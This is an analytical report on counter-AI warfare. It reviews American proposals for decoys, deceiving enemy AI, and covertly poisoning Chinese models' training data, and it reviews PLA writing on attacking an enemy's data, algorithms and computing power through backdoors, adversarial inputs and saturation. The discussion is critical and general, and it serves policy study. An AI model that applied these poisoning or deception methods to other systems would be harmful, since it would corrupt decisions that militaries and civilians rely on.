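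Pikner prefers decoys to camouflage because he expects hiding to become almost impossible. A unit that silences its radios still gives off heat and buys fuel, and a well-trained model could work out the rest from whatever it detects. He also wants to influence what that model learns. If American units practised all their concealment measures in peacetime exercises, the enemy would learn to look for other signs that are harder to hide. He would therefore save many of these measures for a real crisis, contrary to the usual advice to train as you fight.

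The decoys at Zhurihe led Blue's guns to reveal their positions, which gives some support to the basic idea, but Pikner's plan requires much more.

A false unit would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has an independent 80 per cent chance of fooling each of four sensors. It would fool all four only 41 per cent of the time, but at least three 82 per cent of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on how many matching sensor reports the enemy's software requires, which the Army probably wouldn't know.

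The enemy's response would also have to reveal something. Radars emit signals and launchers leave tracks, but a satellite already in orbit reveals little by taking another photograph. A cautious enemy might send one cheap drone to look at the supposed brigade before moving any launchers.

Finally, American forces would need sensors and weapons close enough to exploit the enemy's mistake before the launchers hid again. The enemy built its network to keep such forces away, so the plan may work less well in the areas where the Army most needs it. The plan could also endanger civilians. A false unit at a port could draw missiles there, and Pikner notes that ports are often near cities. He wants the United States and its allies to agree on the protected status of places such as hospitals and religious sites.

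### Deceiving the commander and the AI together

Pikner wants the enemy to act on a false target. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, also Army officers, focus more on what the enemy concludes from things it can plainly see. In the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, they use Operation Fortitude South, the Allied deception before the 1944 Normandy landings, as a model.

The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops in southern England, so they concealed where those troops would land. German planners already thought Calais was the most likely landing site. The Allies encouraged this belief with false headquarters, radio traffic from real and invented units, reports from double agents and the appointment of General George Patton to command a fictitious army. When the landings began in Normandy, German commanders kept their reserves near Calais.

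Askew and Salinas argue that a modern commander must deceive the enemy's AI as well as its officers. One method is to supply accurate but misleading data, so that the AI and the officers draw the wrong conclusion. Another is to make the AI useless by flooding it with false signals, showing it things absent from its training, or attacking its sensors. Its users would then stop trusting it.

Misleading data will work best if the AI and the commander have the same expectations. The Allies knew what German officers believed, but a model's expectations come from its training data and may differ from those of the people it advises. For example, a commander might expect a landing in the north, while the model advising him gives more weight to fuel deliveries than to radio traffic. False radio messages from the north might convince the commander, while real fuel deliveries in the south led the model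 to warn of an attack there. The deception would then work only if the commander ignored the model's correct warning. To avoid this, the deceiver would need to know how the model weighs evidence, or at least have a good substitute to rehearse on.

The two methods also conflict. Misleading an officer through an AI requires the officer to trust it, and flooding the AI destroys that trust. A commander could use them in sequence, misleading the AI before an attack and flooding it once the attack began. Even then, enemy staff who stopped trusting their AI would work more slowly but might also be harder to fool, if Wager was right that a person is harder to defeat than a machine.

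### De Caro's four countermeasures

In C4ISRNET in March 2025, Chuck de Caro, the consultant who compared AI with wartime radar, proposed four countermeasures against Chinese AI. They range from choosing confusing names to burning out computer chips.

De Caro would start by polluting the text from which Chinese language models learn. The Pentagon would give its weapons ambiguous names that already appear all over the internet. He suggests, for example, naming a new fighter aircraft after the actress Stormy Daniels. The Pentagon could also pay a media agency to keep producing misleading text. Chinese analysts would then waste time on irrelevant results. He argues that the polluted text would harm even systems cut off from the internet when they took in updates from online sources.

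His own examples don't support this well. He writes that a search for "Flying Prostitute" finds the B-26 Marauder, an American bomber of the Second World War, so the strange nickname didn't hide the aircraft from the search engine. A language model also uses the surrounding words, so a report on the radar and range of "Stormy Daniels" would probably reveal that the name refers to a weapon. For the plan to work, Chinese developers would have to collect the false text without filtering it out, and it would have to outweigh any accurate text they collected about the weapon. The small number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor doesn't show how many this plan would need, because hiding a widely reported fact is a different and probably harder task.

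The second countermeasure relies on the computer scientist Melvin Conway's argument, made in the 1960s, that organisations design systems that copy their own patterns of communication. De Caro adds that the more dogmatic the designers are, the easier it is to sabotage their work. He proposes that an expert on the PLA's culture lead a team of computer scientists, who would reproduce the PLA's habits and look for the flaws that result. As evidence, he cites Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced pictures of black Nazi soldiers and female Asian popes in February 2024.

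Gemini's users could see those pictures, but the PLA does not let foreigners try its targeting software. The approach would work only if PLA dogma left a particular flaw in a particular model and the Americans could predict that flaw from the culture alone. A substitute model trained on captured data would probably be a better guide to the real model's flaws.

De Caro also hopes to exploit the biases of Chinese leaders. He compares Xi Jinping's demand for rapid military modernisation by 2027 with Hitler's hatred of "Jewish physics", which he says held back the German atomic programme. Haste could lead the PLA to field poorly tested models, but the United States could exploit them only if it knew which ones they were and what was wrong with them. De Caro also reads Xi loosely, treating "informatization" as another word for AI, although the PLA has a separate term, "intelligentized warfare",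 for war in which AI is pervasive.

The last and most concrete countermeasure is to attack the hardware. At data centres, the targets would be water pumps, generators and fuel, which owners seldom protect against attack. De Caro says existing microwave weapons can burn out the electronics of drones and ground robots from about three miles away. He also describes the gyrotron, a more powerful microwave source that might disable a chosen chip from further away, but nobody has yet fielded one as a weapon.

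The 2026 Gulf conflict has since tested part of this idea. Early in the war, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The damage was moderate, but it disrupted services from banking to shopping. On 11 March, a strike on a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran interrupted salary payments to Iranian forces. These cases suggest that an attacker can cause a lot of disruption without destroying a building, but they don't show that any military AI stopped working. To stop one, an attacker would need to know where the model ran and whether the enemy kept a copy elsewhere. Against China, such an attack could also mean bombing the mainland of a nuclear power.

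De Caro goes further and describes the developers of a sufficiently dangerous technology as strategic targets. His precedents include Britain's 1943 raid on Peenemünde, which aimed to kill German rocket scientists. He admits the raid had only marginal success.

### The case for covert data poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, the Army lawyer who favours poisoning enemy models, wants the United States to start secretly in peacetime. His June 2025 article for the Lieber Institute gives his personal views and is mainly a legal argument. Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers war and national defence, allows the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without admitting its role. The president must approve such covert action in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress.

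Under Conti's plan, an intelligence agency would lead the operation and the Pentagon would provide technical help. He cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent. He also points to the joint manual on special operations, which describes how forces may gain secret access to a country and keep watch there before an operation. Conti regards data poisoning as a modern form of such preparation. He also cites a manual on intelligence activities, but it doesn't define specific cyber techniques, so his reading of it is an inference.

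Even if approved under American law, the operation could violate international law. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on a 2024 book chapter, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine how international law would apply to poisoning the data behind China's AI. They think it unlikely that this would count as a use of force, but it might break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. In their view, the answer depends more on the attacker's aim than on whether the data is public or private. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions could be coercion, while a narrower operation might not be. They say they are not advocating such attacks.

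Conti also proposes to apply the principles of the law of armed conflict, although he accepts that they do not bind the United States in peacetime. The poisoners would choose military models and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That limit would be difficult to guarantee, because a model that has learned to misidentify American vehicles may also misidentify others, and its owner may reuse it for something else. Conti recognises that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States.

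The plan would be hard to carry out because the poisoned data would have to get past Chinese developers' checks, and the fault would have to survive until a war that might never come. Conti would prefer to use an insider, and looks for one among the many Chinese students who take doctorates in AI at American universities. But he reports that more than 90 per cent of them stay in the United States after graduating, so most would not be working in a Chinese laboratory.

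He also expects poisoning to weaken the enemy's confidence in its AI, perhaps enough to make it return to slower human decisions. That is hard to do in secret, because an enemy that suspects nothing will trust its model until the model begins to fail. If it discovers the poisoning, it can clean its data and retrain. The United States could gain from suspicion alone by letting China overestimate the extent of the poisoning, but the operation would then be less covert.

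Conti warns that rivals could do the same to American forces, whose models learn partly from data that civilians also use. In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn that as AI analysis spreads, militaries could adopt data corruption as a strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

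The Iranian case shows how hard it could be to separate military from civilian targets. If an enemy army uses a commercial model, anyone who poisons that model also harms its other customers, who might include hospitals and banks in the attacker's own country. De Caro's plan to fill the internet with misleading text carries a similar risk, because American companies train their models on public text too. Poisoning a closed collection of military images would be less likely to harm outsiders, but it would require the access that is hardest to get.

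### What does official doctrine say?

Existing American doctrine offers some support for deceiving an enemy's AI. The Army's 2019 manual on military deception, as Pikner quotes it, describes deception as causing adversaries "to take actions or inactions that are favorable to the commander's objectives". Tricking a machine would fit this definition if it changed what the enemy did. Pikner can therefore cite the manual in support of using false signatures, but applying them to AI is his own idea.

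The U.S. Air Force issued official guidance on AI in 2025, *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to *U.S. Air Force Issues First Doctrine Note on AI*, a summary by the AI auditing company BABL AI, the note treats data poisoning by adversaries as one of the risks of using AI, alongside flawed algorithms and the misuse of surveillance. This is a defensive concern, like the commission's in 2021.

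Strategy documents set priorities and do not tell commanders how to fight. In the foreword to the Air Force's 2026 AI strategy, quoted by New Space Economy, Secretary Troy Meink promises an "AI-first force" that will think and move faster than any adversary. The emphasis is on getting useful tools to the troops quickly. A force could outpace an enemy this way without attacking its AI.

*Memo to Hegseth*, an opinion piece in The Blaze addressed to the new secretary of defense, argues that the United States needs a doctrine for countering AI and troops trained in it, as well as better technology. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) likewise draws on the war in Ukraine to call for changes to deception doctrine, training and organisation.

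Military writers still focus mostly on drones, as the Defense Science Board complained in 2020. The Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), a collection of articles on autonomous systems, has four articles on countering unmanned systems, all about drones. Another three cover cyber and electronic warfare, but no title in the collection refers to attacking an enemy's AI.

The public record may understate what the United States can do. The Defense Science Board's task force on counter-autonomy left its recommendation on intelligence out of the published summary because it was sensitive. The board does not post the full study and tells readers to contact it instead. If the government had already begun poisoning foreign models under Title 50, it would have good reason to keep that out of its manuals and budgets.

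## Why do Chinese military theorists put AI and cognition at the centre of war?

Chinese writers are more likely than American ones to start from a theory of history, in which the technology of each age determines how armies fight. They expect AI to run much of an army's sensing and command, which also makes AI worth attacking. American proposals for attacking AI mostly start from a particular weakness, such as unreliable training data.

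### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

The PLA divides its modernisation into three stages. In mechanized warfare, machines replace human strength, and success depends on how far weapons can move and shoot and how much they destroy. Informatized warfare links those weapons through networks, so that a radar in one place can guide a missile fired from another. Denying the enemy information then matters as much as destroying its tanks. Intelligentized warfare builds on both stages, with AI pervading sensing, command and weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a RAND review of recent PLA writing, explains that the third stage follows from the second because modern networked weapons produce vast amounts of data, which the army needs AI to manage.

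Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentization" at the Communist Party's congress in October 2017. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined 52 articles on the subject that Chinese official media published over the next three years. Most of the articles did not define intelligentized warfare, and the writers who discussed it had not agreed on a definition.

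Chinese theorists also disagree about how new intelligentized warfare is. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University ties each form of war to a form of production. Farming societies fought with spears and swords and industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, so he argues that an economy that runs on AI will have its own kind of war. Two authors at the PLA's infantry college instead call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, traces such disagreements partly to different forecasts of how quickly AI will improve. If intelligentized warfare is a continuation of informatized warfare, the PLA can adapt its existing methods for attacking networks, but a complete break would require new ones.

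PLA writers commonly name data, algorithms and computing power as the foundations of intelligentized warfare. Of the 52 articles in the CNA study, 31 discussed at least one of the three. One author compares data to resources, algorithms to intelligence and computing power to speed. Another, Chai Shan, argues that the side with more complete data, better algorithms and stronger computers is more likely to win.

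Even a large collection of data is of little use if it describes a different kind of war from the one being fought. PLA writers recognise part of the problem. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) quotes authors who point out that data from reconnaissance and intercepted messages arrive unlabelled and mixed with the enemy's deceptions. Wang and colleagues at RAND found researchers who complained of too little real data on underwater operations and air combat, and writers who feared that an enemy would use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive the PLA's own AI.

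The three foundations also depend on one another. Chai writes that without strong computing power, an army cannot fight an intelligentized war however good its data and algorithms are. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can cut off the computing power does not need to corrupt the data.

### Paralysing a system of systems

The PLA was interested in attacking networks long before it was interested in AI. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study for the US Pacific Command, explains that PLA theorists watched two decades of American operations and concluded that modern war is a contest between whole "operational systems". An operational system is a system of systems that the PLA would assemble for a particular campaign. Its five main parts are command, reconnaissance and intelligence, firepower, support, and "information confrontation", which includes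 jamming and cyber attack.

The theory of how to win such a contest is called system destruction warfare. Its aim is to paralyse the enemy's system, which may not require destroying most of the enemy's forces. Engstrom found that PLA texts recommend four kinds of target:

- the flow of information, such as important data links
- essential capabilities, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower
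- the physical sites and networks that provide those capabilities
- the timing of the cycle in which the enemy finds a target, attacks it and checks the result.

Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the attack in two stages. The PLA would first bring down the enemy's information networks, by physical and other means, and then use long-range precision weapons against units that could no longer support one another. Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, expects AI to manage these networks in future, and argues that only AI will be able to analyse them fast enough to attack them. He is explaining why the PLA wants AI for itself, but if AI manages the enemy's networks, it is also a natural target. A program that combines sensor reports and assigns weapons falls under all four headings: false reports corrupt the information it passes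 on, its failure removes a capability, its computers are a physical site, and any delay upsets the timing.

A hypothetical army has 40 missile launchers, each able to fire once an hour. Its targeting program finds 40 targets an hour, but without the program its staff can find only ten. Disabling the program cuts useful shots from 40 an hour to ten, as much as destroying 30 launchers would. But all 40 launchers survive and can fire at the full rate again as soon as someone starts a backup copy. The attacker therefore has to exploit the interruption quickly, which is the purpose of the second step in Dahm's sequence.

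How much an army suffers from losing its network also depends on how well it can fight without it. Wuthnow's 2026 briefing at the US National Defense University, *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, lists "mission command" among American advantages. Under this approach, junior officers know what their commander wants to achieve and can act without waiting for orders. In 2018 Engstrom warned that the PLA did not yet have many of the systems its theorists described. Wuthnow judges that it now has the ideas, organisation and technology for system destruction warfare.

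### What do PLA writers mean by cognitive warfare?

Cognitive warfare is the effort to shape how an enemy's commanders, troops or public perceive and decide. Some Chinese authors use the term more broadly. A 2024 paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, quotes one who includes legal, trade, diplomatic and technological warfare. Others want cognitive operations to start before the fighting and continue after it.

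Several authors in the CNA study consider cognitive warfare the most important part of intelligentized warfare. They reason that people fight wars for political ends, so the most effective way to win is to change what the enemy's people think. If their will to fight collapses, a battle may be unnecessary. This argument does not depend on AI, but AI adds new ways of reaching people and gives commanders a new source of information that an enemy can corrupt.

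Some of this writing is about influencing the public. The Special Competitive Studies Project describes a Chinese concept called "algorithmic cognitive warfare", which relies on the software that chooses what each user of a social media site sees. A 2023 Chinese journal article divides such an operation into six stages. An invented campaign about slow relief after a flood shows how they would work:

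1. The operators use personal data to identify people likely to be angry about the delay.
2. They attract these people's attention with posts generated to suit their mood.
3. They make the issue appear to spread naturally, so that readers think they have reached their own conclusions.
4. The site's recommendation software brings people who react in the same way together in groups.
5. The operators send further messages to steer the groups.
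6. They watch how members reward and police one another, and use this to predict how each group will respond.

The think tank is unsure whether the PLA could do all this, which would require huge amounts of personal data. This would not be counter-AI warfare in the strict sense, because the recommendation software would work much as its owner intended and the operation would not disable any military AI.

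Other authors want to put pressure on commanders. Li Yi, in the *People's Daily*, describes weakening their ability to make decisions and their will to resist. Some proposed methods are far-fetched. Two authors in the CNA study write about using electrical brain signals to "inject" thoughts into a person's head. Takagi, in *New Tech, New Concepts*, recounts a scenario by the strategist Pang Hongliang in which tiny robots, perhaps disguised as small animals, enter a president's room and threaten the president's family. Another Chinese author cites unnamed media reports that American forces used a brain-control weapon in Iraq in 2007. Such passages are poor evidence of what the PLA can do. The robots would also be targeting a person, who might not be using AI at all.

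Manipulating the machines that inform commanders is counter-AI warfare in the strict sense, and many PLA authors also treat it as cognitive warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that these writers propose falsifying data, blocking access to it, tampering with command software and taking control of enemy systems. The writers want such attacks to affect commanders' decisions, and they expect the enemy to understand less, react more slowly and make errors of judgement.

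Xu Chunlei and two co-authors, whom Iida cites, offer a possible reason for linking AI and cognition. They call today's command systems external tools of the human brain, but expect future systems to become an extension of it, with people and machines forming a "command brain". On this view, corrupting the software also damages the commander's thinking.

But the broad use of the term can be confusing. Dong Jianmin, writing in a PLA-affiliated newspaper, cites an attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six. Dong calls this a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain". But taking over a drone electronically need not involve deceiving a person or an AI. The example shows that PLA authors may describe ordinary electronic warfare in cognitive terms. Some also leave machines out of the definition, as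 in the *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read, which define the target of cognitive operations as a human being.

### Will machines replace commanders?

PLA writers disagree about whether people will continue to make the decisions in war. If a machine decides alone, an attacker only has to fool the machine, but a commander who reviews the machine's advice may notice the deception.

Most of the Chinese theorists in the CNA study want to keep people in charge, at least of strategy. Some appeal to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others argue that machines lack the creativity to surprise an enemy. One adds that the vulnerability of AI is a reason to keep people in command, because every weapon has its "Achilles heel" and it takes human ingenuity to find the weak points of intelligent weapons and disable them.

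A minority of theorists expects machines to take over because war will become too fast and complicated for people. One author points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and concludes that such systems will eventually make decisions without people. The comparison is weak, because both Go players can see the whole board and neither can falsify what the other sees. Two other PLA writers make a similar objection, noting that information in combat is incomplete and inconsistent.

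According to Iida, Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science propose dividing authority between people and AI by level of command. AI would command fast tactical work such as missile defence and have some authority in planning campaigns. People would decide when to start and stop fighting, and would control weapons that can kill on a large scale. They would also take direct command of tactical operations that were politically sensitive or unusually complex. This is a sensible response to the problem of speed, but people would have the least time to check the AI in missile defence, where an enemy has good reason to use decoys.

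The official position has consistently been that a human commander has the final authority or responsibility. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase came from greater coverage of the subject. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share stating the position rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

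Xi may nevertheless be moving in the other direction. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior commanders with substantial operational experience. By August only Xi and a career discipline officer remained on the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. Three American researchers argue, based on thousands of procurement requests, that China's leaders may want AI to make up for officers they do not fully trust. Lim discusses their argument but found almost no support for it in the army's newspaper.

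### How much authority do these writings carry?

China's official strategy gives intelligentized warfare less prominence than the commentary does. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Wuthnow lists "informationized local wars" (another translation of "informatized") as the basis of the current military strategy, which also dates from 2019. Systems confrontation has firmer official support. In its 2015 white paper, the government called for forces able to prevail in "system-vs-system operations", and Engstrom also found the idea in PLA doctrine and dozens of textbooks.

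The *PLA Daily*, the commission's official newspaper, carries less authority than a white paper. Dahm calls its articles on new subjects "far from authoritative guidance", although the military tacitly endorses them by publishing them. The newspaper also prints debates, so a single article may represent only one side. Lim regards a position that the newspaper repeats for years as evidence of what the institution is willing to endorse. Readers can't tell from such a position what officers privately believe, which weapons work or what orders commanders would receive in a war.

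Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 were about intelligentization, and he counted how many pointed to each of four main uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Articles | Share of the 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | 30% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% |
| Operations in the cognitive domain | 14 | 11% |
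| Awareness of the battlefield | 10 | 8% |

Takagi's earlier article, which drew on Pang's book, called direct control of the enemy's will the core of intelligentized warfare. These figures suggest that the newspaper was more interested in helping Chinese commanders make decisions. But they may understate its interest in cognitive warfare, because the 132 articles exclude any on that subject that did not mention AI.

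Officers' books carry even less authority. In 1999 two Chinese air force colonels published *Unrestricted Warfare* in a personal capacity. The English edition was subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, and foreign journalists and policymakers mistook the book for official strategy, which it never became. Takagi cites this as a warning, but argues that Pang's case is different because Xi officially adopted his theory in 2019. This overstates the adoption, since that year's white paper mentioned intelligentized warfare but did not adopt Pang's methods.

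Technical journals show what researchers are working on, but not necessarily what troops can use. Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025, though they sometimes had access only to abstracts. They found reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but they found only concepts for using it to speed up combat decisions and no evidence that units had done so. Chinese state television has since reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

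Lim found some 340 *PLA Daily* articles that linked AI to the quality or management of data. The newspaper also wrote more often about fabricated data, using the term 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article suggesting that officers frightened by the purges might file false reports that would mislead the PLA's own AI. Such reports could have much the same effect as data poisoning by an enemy. They would mainly affect software that uses reports on readiness and supplies, and would matter much less for targeting systems trained on sensor data. The newspaper's writers may have missed the connection, or they may have been unable to publish it because it would mean blaming Xi's purges.

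## How does the PLA propose to defeat an enemy's AI?

Bad data can mislead an enemy's AI as easily as the PLA's own, and Chinese military writers have made this part of a plan of attack. Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer report in Defense One that *PLA Daily* set out the plan in May 2025, in a series on intelligentized warfare. It targets the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power, which PLA writers also name as the foundations of their own future forces. According to *PLA Daily*, the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack all three at once.

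The Chinese original is probably an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie that *PLA Daily* printed on 20 May 2025. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, an Asia Society newsletter, translate its title as "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare". They briefly summarise Kang and Li's argument that rivals such as the United States will rely heavily on AI, so the PLA should learn to anticipate and disrupt those rivals' algorithms and decision cycles. The summary fits Graham and Singer's account but does not mention the three targets.

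The South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025), dated a day after the article appeared, adds a little more support. In it Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, singles out the PLA's emphasis on combining "hard and soft combat capabilities", which Graham and Singer also describe. The rest of the detail, including the division into three, comes from Graham and Singer alone.

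### From a risk to a weapon

Five years earlier, *PLA Daily* had treated the same weakness as a danger to manage. *Managing the Risks of Intelligentization* (Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, May 2020) listed five kinds of risk. One was that great powers might field unreliable AI because none of them dared to fall behind. Another was that armies routinely break into one another's systems, while algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data. The article covered this in one sentence and did not suggest poisoning anyone else's data.

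The newspaper printed a more aggressive version in April 2021. In *Beware of "Data Risks" in Operational Planning*, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (2021) predicted that deception with data would spread from people to machines and would go on in peacetime as well as in war. Most of the article is a warning to Chinese commanders, with examples from long before computers.

One example they give is the Allied deception before the Normandy landings. They write that the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to Calais for every one sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A program that estimated the landing site from these figures alone would have given Calais a probability of two thirds. Nobody would have needed to tamper with the program, because the Allies' real flights and bombing had produced the misleading pattern.

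Their other example comes from the fourth century BC. The general Sun Bin had his invading army light 100,000 cooking fires on one day, 50,000 on the next and 30,000 on the third. His opponent, Pang Juan, concluded that more than half the invaders had deserted, and marched into an ambush. Xu and Shi think Pang should also have studied the army's horses, grain and footprints. A model that relies on one kind of sensor can make the same mistake.

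Xu and Shi then apply the lesson to AI. They warn that an enemy can shift troops, set out decoys and simulate deployments to produce large amounts of useless, outdated or duplicate data, which may "infect" intelligent weapons and make them behave unintelligently. They want the PLA to filter out such data and to become good at making bad data of its own, to hide its intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions. Most of their methods would mislead or overload a system that has already been trained, so they are not data poisoning in the strict sense.

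The idea of combining hard and soft attacks predates 2025. In July 2021, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong recommended the combination against drones in a newspaper article carried by the PLA's news website (China Military Online, 2021). They cited two operations, neither of which depended on the enemy using AI. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011, reportedly by electronic deception. In 1982, Israel used drones to lure Syrian crews into switching on their radars, then destroyed more than ten missile sites.

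By 2024 some Chinese military researchers were using the vocabulary of machine-learning security. Graham and Singer cite a study from that year in which PLA researchers listed data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks as forms of soft kill. "Reversal" could mean either swapping the labels on training examples or working backwards from a model to its data.

Another article, *Offensive and Defensive Operations and Future Trends of Intelligent Warfare*, by Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024), appeared in the defence technology journal *Guofang Keji*. Tong and Huang work at an engineering institute in Chongqing. In their abstract, they discuss the balance between attack and defence in general terms and call for China to build up its intelligent forces faster. They don't mention any of the four techniques in the abstract, so there is no good reason to assume that theirs is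 the study Graham and Singer cite.

The later texts treat the subject more specifically and focus more on offence. However, the texts have different authors, and nothing indicates that the later ones built on the earlier ones, so they aren't evidence of a single programme developing over five years.

### Attacking data

Under the 2025 plan, the PLA would feed junk data into the enemy's systems, distort what sensors pick up and slip in corrupted examples. Coatings and emitters would change a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures to make it resemble another. Some devices would imitate the vibration of a different engine.

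Most of these methods of deception are old. A dummy tank with a heater inside can fool a soldier with a thermal sight, and a false report can fool a clerk. AI changes which details the deceiver has to get right. A model trained only to recognise the shape of a vehicle may ignore the missing tracks around a decoy that a person may notice. A model may also react to a faint regularity in the heat pattern that no person would look for.

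Corrupting training examples is new, because it works only on a system that learns. A disguise works while a sensor is looking at it, but a corrupted example has no effect until the enemy trains a model on it. A disguise can also become a corrupted example. If an enemy films a lorry disguised as a mobile radar and labels the footage "radar", the lorry has deceived the analyst and may also mislead a model later trained on that footage.

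The PLA's categories don't match those of Western security researchers. NIST classes both disguising a vehicle from a trained model and using a calculated pattern as evasion attacks. The PLA plan puts the disguise under data and the pattern under algorithms.

### Attacking algorithms

Attacks on algorithms exploit the way a model reaches its answers. Graham and Singer mention crafted inputs, logic tricks and interference with "reward" signals, which leads the enemy's AI to waste time on searches. The crafted inputs are presumably adversarial examples, which work only on learned models.

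A reward is a score that measures how well a program is doing. Many programs receive rewards only during training, so an enemy on the battlefield can't alter them. But a program that plans a search still has to score its options during the mission. Suppose a drone has enough fuel to inspect ten places, and always goes where its software estimates the best chance of finding a launcher. The launcher's hiding place scores 20 per cent. The defender puts cheap radio emitters in 12 empty places, which raises the score of each to 30 per cent. The drone inspects ten of them and returns without finding the launcher, although its software has worked as designed.

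Better software could limit the damage by lowering the scores of the remaining emitters after finding nothing at two or three, then moving on. The trick would also work on older search programs without machine learning, and on a person following fixed rules.

### Attacking computing power

Computing power is the most conventional of the three targets, since armies have long bombed headquarters and jammed radios for similar reasons. For a hard kill, the PLA would strike data centres and communication links with weapons or cyberattacks. For a soft kill, it would flood the area with electromagnetic noise to tie up scarce processors and slow the enemy's decisions. Neither method depends on the target using machine learning.

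Noise may be less effective than the plan implies. It can drown out a signal, but software can often discard it quickly. To occupy a processor for long, false signals have to look enough like real targets to need checking.

*PLA Daily* contributors Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) write in *Understanding the Change in Ways of Knowing in Intelligentized Warfare* that algorithms will judge how reliable and up to date each piece of information is and screen out what fails. They also expect drones, soldiers and command posts to share information, so that if an attack disables one headquarters, the others keep a basic picture of the battle. They are describing the PLA's future, but the United States could build such a system too, and flooding it with false information or bombing its main data centre would then achieve less.

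| Method | Target in the PLA plan | Does it need a learned model to work? |
|---|---|---|
| False radar, heat or visual signatures | Data | No |
| Junk data | Data | No |
| Corrupted training examples | Data | Yes |
| Calculated inputs | Algorithms | Yes |
| Interference with rewards | Algorithms | Only if the aim is to corrupt learning |
| Unexpected behaviour | Algorithms | No |
| Strikes and cyberattacks | Computing power | No |
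| Saturation | Computing power | No |

One reason to attack all three targets at once is that it raises the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If each attack had an independent 40 per cent chance of disabling the enemy's targeting program, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 per cent. Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, since an enemy that checks its data carefully probably guards its computers too.

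One success can also waste another, because a poisoned model in a wrecked data centre gives nobody bad advice.

### Algorithm against algorithm

Some PLA analysts describe joint operations as a contest between algorithms. Graham and Singer report that these analysts advise testing how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvring in ways that don't fit the patterns the enemy's models have learned. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, also list "algorithm confrontation" among the things that will matter more in drone warfare, but they don't explain how to win it.

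The argument depends on models learning from past examples. Suppose an American program is trained on records of 100 Chinese exercises, and in 90 of them a missile unit left its firing position by the nearest paved road. The program will probably recommend watching that road. A Chinese commander who knows this can send decoys down the road and take the launchers across the fields.

To do this, the PLA would have to learn before the war what the enemy's model would predict. One way is to work out what data the model was trained on. Freedberg reports that the US Army scientist Brian Sadler has said anyone who knows a system's training data can devise ways to fool it. The PLA has an advantage here, because much of the data in an American model of Chinese behaviour must come from watching the PLA. Chinese officers know which exercises foreign satellites could have observed, but not which images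 the Americans kept, how they labelled them or what simulated data they added.

The PLA could also study how American forces react. Zhang and Meng expect AI to sift large volumes of communications for an opposing commander's personal habits, and then estimate how likely the commander is to choose each course of action. If a model drafts the commander's plans, some of those apparent habits may come from the model. But intercepted orders show only what the staff decided, so the PLA would struggle to tell which patterns came from the model and which from the commander.

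Testing a disguise would take a long time. Suppose a Chinese ship normally draws a patrol aircraft on 60 per cent of its voyages, and a disguise would cut this to 40 per cent. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), the navy would need about 95 voyages with the disguise and 95 without. Each disguised voyage would give the Americans another chance to study the disguise. Bad weather or a shortage of aircraft could also change the results without any change in the model.

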